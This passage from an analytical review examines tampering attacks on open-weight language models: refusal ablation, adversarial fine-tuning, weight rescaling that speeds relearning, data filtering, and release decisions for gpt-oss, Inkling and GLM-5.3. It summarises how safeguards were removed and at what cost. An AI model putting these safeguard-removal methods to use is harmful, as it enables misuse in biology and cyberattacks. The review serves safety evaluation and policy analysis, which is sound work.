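For SEAM, most versions did very little, but the one that did best on separate requests reached 84% with a single try, so SEAM's failure on this benchmark is real. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, a single version chosen in advance reached only 8%, while five reached 90%. For TAR, repeated tries account for much more of the result. Its rate on HarmBench barely changed, from 29% without ablation to 30% with one random version.

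The TAR figures also conflict with one another. The table above gives 68% for the full search on AdvBench, but the paper's main comparison gives 62%. For HarmBench the two figures are 77% and 33%, a gap too large to be rounding, though the paper describes both as the same search. On a third benchmark, BeaverTails, they agree at 26%, but a later experiment with a different judge and different test questions gives 83%. TAR did better than SEAM in all of these comparisons, so it is fairly safe to rank it higher, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. TAR also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from the original model's 68% to 47%, while SEAM reduced it only to 63%.

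Ablation itself reduced the model's general ability only slightly. One version, chosen in advance, lowered SEAM's accuracy on MMLU from 63.0% to 61.5%, so its high success rate does not seem to come from breaking the model.

### Why the two studies rank activation attacks differently

An attack on activations was among the weakest in one study and the most effective in the other. The simplest explanation is that the studies used different attacks. Unlike an embedding perturbation, refusal ablation directly targets something the model uses to refuse, so the mild effect of embedding perturbations is very little evidence about the effect of refusal ablation.

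The choice of safeguards also favoured ablation. SEAM and TAR train models specifically to resist fine-tuning, so it is not surprising that a different attack got around them. Defences against ablation can also fail against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues designed one that cut ablation's success on BeaverTails from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's success at about 77%. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning also broke a model trained against simulated refusal ablation.

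Finally, the studies gave their attacks different advantages. Hossain and colleagues searched 40 configurations of each attack and reported the average score of the best one. If two tampered versions of a model each answered a different half of the requests, that method would give a success rate of 50%, while counting a request as answered if either version answered it would give 100%. In the one direct comparison by Kuo and colleagues, ablation beat fine-tuning against every safeguard that did not include their own defence, but they used a single fine-tuning configuration, and only a tenth of its training data was harmful.

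Either way of counting can be realistic. Someone with the weights can try 96 versions, but then has to recognise the right answer among the replies. That is easy if the rest are refusals, but harder if they are confident mistakes, particularly for a novice, whom evaluators often worry about most. It would help if studies reported both the best single version and the best of many, with the same search budget for each attack.

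The main lesson for an evaluator choosing tests is to include refusal ablation as well as fine-tuning, especially since ablation takes little compute. An embedding attack is not a substitute. Ability limits should also be set relative to the model before the safeguard was added, or a defence can get credit for making the model worse. There is little other guidance. Casper and colleagues say that researchers don't yet have a general understanding of which attack configurations are necessary and which are redundant.

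### Models that never learned the material

The safeguards described so far are meant to suppress what a model has already learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered text and others on text without documents that contained terms typical of biothreat research. The filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is another name for representation rerouting, which had the best unlearning score in the 2025 experiment.

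Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately without seeing the others.

Before any attack, filtering and circuit breaking performed about equally well. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. When the team trained directly on biothreat-related papers, the filtered models substantially resisted the attack for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the safeguards added after training withstood.

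The exception was latent perturbation, which worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice questions. It failed when the model rated each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack relied on a general trick for multiple-choice tests. Feng and colleagues found the same problem with fine-tuning.

Filtering has limits that these attacks don't show. It did not stop the models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer. Circuit breaking did, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with such a passage. The models were also weak for their size, and the 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data may be harder to get than computing power, and note that creating WMDP and its accompanying datasets cost over $200,000.

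How much resistance filtering provides also depends on how it is measured. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical text out of the training data of models with up to a billion parameters, then measured how much medical text it took to undo the filtering. At a billion parameters, about 100,000 tokens were enough for the filtered model to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. That is a tiny fraction of 300 million tokens, but the two results may not conflict. A model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers much faster than the facts in them.

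Applying unlearning after filtering raised the requirement only to 150,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi raised it to 2.1 million, about 20 times that of filtering alone, by suppressing the subject throughout training. Every 50 steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The advantage grew with model size, from a factor of three in the smallest model, but 2.1 million tokens of medical text is still easy to find.

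Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. They argue that a model's behaviour doesn't determine how fast it learns. If an attacker multiplies one set of weights by a number and divides another set by the same number, their product can stay exactly the same, and so can the model's output. But the size of each training step relative to the weights changes, so fine-tuning may go faster or slower. They also construct a simple example in which a model's internal representation contains no information about the right answers, yet a single training step recovers them.

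They tried such a rescaling on the published *Deep Ignorance* models, training for 293 steps on WMDP-Bio questions and running each attack three times. The table shows the average final accuracy on the training questions and on held-out ones.

| Model | Training questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original scale | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original scale | 58.5% | 45.3% |
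| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the apparent resistance is an artefact of how the model's weights are scaled, but that seems too strong. Rescaling closed the gap on the training questions, which a model can partly memorise, but only about 60% of it on the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge. The accuracies also varied by several points between runs, and 293 steps is far short of 10,000. Still, rescaling takes an attacker almost no effort, so a test without it can overstate a model's resistance. A fair comparison would put both models in whichever form learns fastest.

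## How tampering tests bear on decisions to release weights

A company can repair or withdraw a model it hosts, but nobody can recall published weights. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month. A developer therefore has to estimate before release what people could do with a model after changing it.

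Steering and refusal ablation supply part of that estimate by showing how easily someone can remove refusals. The results so far suggest that a developer should assume someone will. The developer also needs to know what the model can do once it stops refusing, and how much more a skilled person could teach it. Capability fine-tuning, which trains the model to get better at a dangerous task, is a way to find out.

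A developer can compare the result of a tampering test with a fixed limit, or with what people can already do using other models. The second comparison gives the marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what available models already allow.

### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI attacked the larger of its two gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. The company assumed an adversary with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This adversary could not build a comparable model from scratch but could do a lot of extra training on an existing one, which makes it far stronger than the adversaries in most tampering research.

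The team used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that meet a goal. Rewarding compliance with unsafe requests brought the refusal rate close to 0% while preserving scores on a general science benchmark. The team then trained one version to do better at biology with access to a web browser, and another to solve capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string.

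Gryphon Free Response, a biology test, shows why testing only the released version would have been a mistake. It asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released model scored zero because it refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The table compares the fine-tuned version with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with the rival open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

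| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on creating threats | Worse | Within noise of all three |
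| TroubleshootingBench | Faults in unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four tests by SecureBio, on average | Pathogens, virology and molecular biology | Similar | About 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its comparison with open models is narrower than OpenAI's.

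Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at debugging protocols. The cybersecurity training achieved very little, partly because the original model had never refused in those tests. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3 on the puzzles, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

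OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. But scoring below o3 does not make gpt-oss as safe as o3, since OpenAI could monitor o3's users and cut them off. The margin was also fairly thin, as OpenAI was already treating another of its models, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

The comparison with open rivals is flawed because Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the rivals. Suppose gpt-oss scores 60 after fine-tuning, and a rival scores 56 as released but would score 60 after the same treatment. The measured gap would be 4 even though the true gap is 0. This bias makes the marginal risk of gpt-oss look too large, so it strengthens the conclusion that the risk was small. The team may also have introduced the opposite bias by failing to get the most out of gpt-oss. They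 list several possible reasons, including small training sets, simple tools and the lack of further training on the kinds of documents that OpenAI had filtered out. I expect the first bias to be larger, since the rivals got no fine-tuning at all, but we can't tell from the study.

OpenAI says on the web page accompanying *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* that the results contributed to its decision to release the model. The paper leaves the final judgement to a wider process that also considers threat models and available safeguards, so it is hard to know how much worse the results would have had to be to stop the release.

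### Inkling and the developers who report nothing

Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes the assessment behind both releases. The company tested for dangerous knowledge, misuse and harmful content, and ran a fine-tuning study to estimate worst-case abilities. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage.

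Thinking Machines Lab's fine-tuning study of Inkling was narrower than OpenAI's. The published description covers removing refusals, but not training the model to become better at biology or hacking. Such a test can reveal what Inkling already knows, but an adversary with a million dollars might be able to make it more capable. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) concludes that the model adds no material risk beyond that of other open models, but it gives no scores for the versions with refusals suppressed, so outsiders cannot see how close the comparison was.

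Other scores in the model card offer some indirect support. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, beat Inkling on two coding tests, by 82.7% to 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 62.1% to 54.3% on SWE-bench Pro. Someone looking for an open model to write attack software probably already had a better option than Inkling. These scores are weak evidence about the models' abilities in biology, though.

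The card also shows that ordinary refusal tests can contribute little to release decisions. On StrongREJECT, scored here so that higher is better, all nine open and closed models in the comparison got between 98.0% and 99.8%. Tampering broke every model that Hossain and colleagues tested, so a score near 100% before tampering gives almost no information about how well an open-weight model resists misuse.

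Thinking Machines also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, and Inkling-Small shows why this matters. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), a compressed version of the smaller model runs on a single high-end GPU, while Inkling needs at least four. Yet Inkling-Small scores 40% on a general index of ability, and Inkling scores 41%. The smaller model puts nearly the same ability within reach of more people, which comparing scores alone would not show. The increase in access was probably small, because DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open model of about the same size as Inkling-Small, also scores 40%.

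Thinking Machines proposes to release future models in stages. A developer could first give a limited group access through an API, with the model running on the company's servers, then open monitored access to everyone, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. An intermediate stage can be hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt the model while the developer can see what they do and revoke access. The company says it still has to work out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* also treats estimating how fast safeguards degrade as an attacker spends more time, data or effort as an open problem.

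Developers rarely report tampering tests. Casper and colleagues looked at ten popular families of language models from 2025, the most downloaded from each of ten organisations. Only the documentation for gpt-oss reported tampering tests. Six of the ten mentioned curating training data for safety, at least briefly, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance or a staged release. Casper and colleagues stress that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing.

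They also wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. The Inkling assessment makes that claim out of date, or nearly so, although Thinking Machines doesn't place Inkling at the very frontier and published its fuller account two weeks after releasing the weights.

### The trouble with marginal risk

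Both companies relied heavily on marginal risk. The argument for this is that withholding a model protects hardly anyone if attackers can download an equally good one. This reasoning is sound for one developer who takes everyone else's releases as given, but each release then becomes part of the baseline used to judge the next.

Suppose serious danger begins at 50 on some scale, the best open model scores 30, and developers follow a rule that allows any release adding no more than 3 points. Seven releases could take the best score to

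30 + 7 × 3 = 51

without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about exactly this and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well. Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of their tests had confidence intervals several points wide, so a developer could easily dismiss a real gain of 3 points as noise.

Open models have advanced a long way since gpt-oss. The fine-tuned gpt-oss performed at or below the level of o3 in nearly every test. Less than a year later, in June 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, rated the model's overall abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and its cyber abilities level with those of Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

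The rule also becomes most permissive when the danger is greatest, because once one developer has published a dangerous model, every later model of equal ability has a marginal risk close to zero. A developer who spends money on filtering its training data gets little credit, because attackers can use the dangerous one already published.

A fixed limit avoids this, but a developer who respects the limit while others ignore it gives up the benefits of release and prevents little harm. Thinking Machines says that a model's failure to advance the frontier of dangerous abilities is not sufficient grounds for releasing it. However, the additional factors it names, such as accessibility and ease of customisation, still concern what Inkling might add to existing risk and don't set a limit on total risk.

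### What openness offers in return

Withholding weights still has drawbacks. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute argues in *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that users of an open model also don't have to worry that its provider will change or discontinue it.

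Releasing weights also helps outside research, including research on tampering. Arditi and colleagues could find the refusal direction only because they had access to the activations of open models. Thinking Machines says that much of what researchers know about how shallow refusals are also depended on access to open models. Casper and colleagues add that the release of DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier.

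Defenders can also adapt models for their own purposes. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI turned gpt-oss into classifiers that check text against a safety policy.

It is less clear that defenders need public weights. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with strong hacking abilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This gave defenders a head start that an immediate open release would not have given them. However, open weights would have let organisations outside the programme use the model too.

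### GLM-5.3 after release

According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks to run safety tests. In September, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic published an analysis in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a good reason for other groups to repeat the tests.

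*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing the model's safeguards at about $1,200, citing the same analysis. At that price, the model's abilities matter much more than its refusals. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known browser bug into a working attack, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. The benchmark has only 41 tasks, so the attempts probably weren't independent, which makes it even harder to tell the models apart.

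In a second test, the models tried to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%, while GLM-5.2 had never succeeded. Anthropic interprets this as the crossing of a threshold. A few successes in a set of 100 tasks are weak evidence for that on their own, though they are consistent with the ExploitBench result.

The apparent marginal risk depends on the baseline. GLM-5.3 added little to what Mythos Preview could do, but the public could not use Mythos Preview. The increase seems much larger when compared with earlier open models. In July, American and British government testers had found that Kimi K3, another open model, did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks.

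People modified GLM-5.3 almost at once. On 31 August a start-up called Abliteration announced a version without refusals, according to *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. The company said it had used orthogonalization (refusal ablation written into the weights) and had preserved the model's reasoning and coding abilities. It markets the model for offensive cyber work and testing the security of other systems.

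### Counting modified models

Ready-made models with their safeguards removed are common. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave a separate figure of about 7,000 models with safeguards deliberately removed.

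These counts show that removing safeguards is routine, but they are poor evidence about harm. Uploaders choose the tags, and a tag doesn't establish that a model complies with harmful requests, still works well, or was ever capable of anything dangerous. Several entries may be versions of the same model. The counts also don't measure how many people use the models or for what. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine". The counts could also be too low, since people who plan to do harm have no reason to upload or label their models.

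A better measure would combine download counts, tests of what the most popular modified models can do, and reports of misuse. It still would not show how much of the misuse would have happened anyway. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, says determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he still sees a difference between that and giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed.

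### What governments ask for

UK AISI gives the most direct official support for tampering tests. It says auditors cannot assess the risks of modifying a model by testing only inputs and outputs. It recommends audits with full access to open-weight systems, including tests of worst-case abilities after adversarial fine-tuning.

Other rules have been slower to adapt. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from Brussels, argued that existing governance frameworks were not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can remove. In August 2026 the US government introduced a voluntary scheme for pre-release safety checks, but 商傳媒 reports that it doesn't cover open models.

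CAISI assessed the GLM models after their weights were released. It finished its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after release and described the safeguards as mixed, partly because they allowed the model to help develop cyberattacks. In September it called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These findings could help defenders prepare and give later developers a baseline, but they came too late to affect Z.ai's decisions to release the weights.
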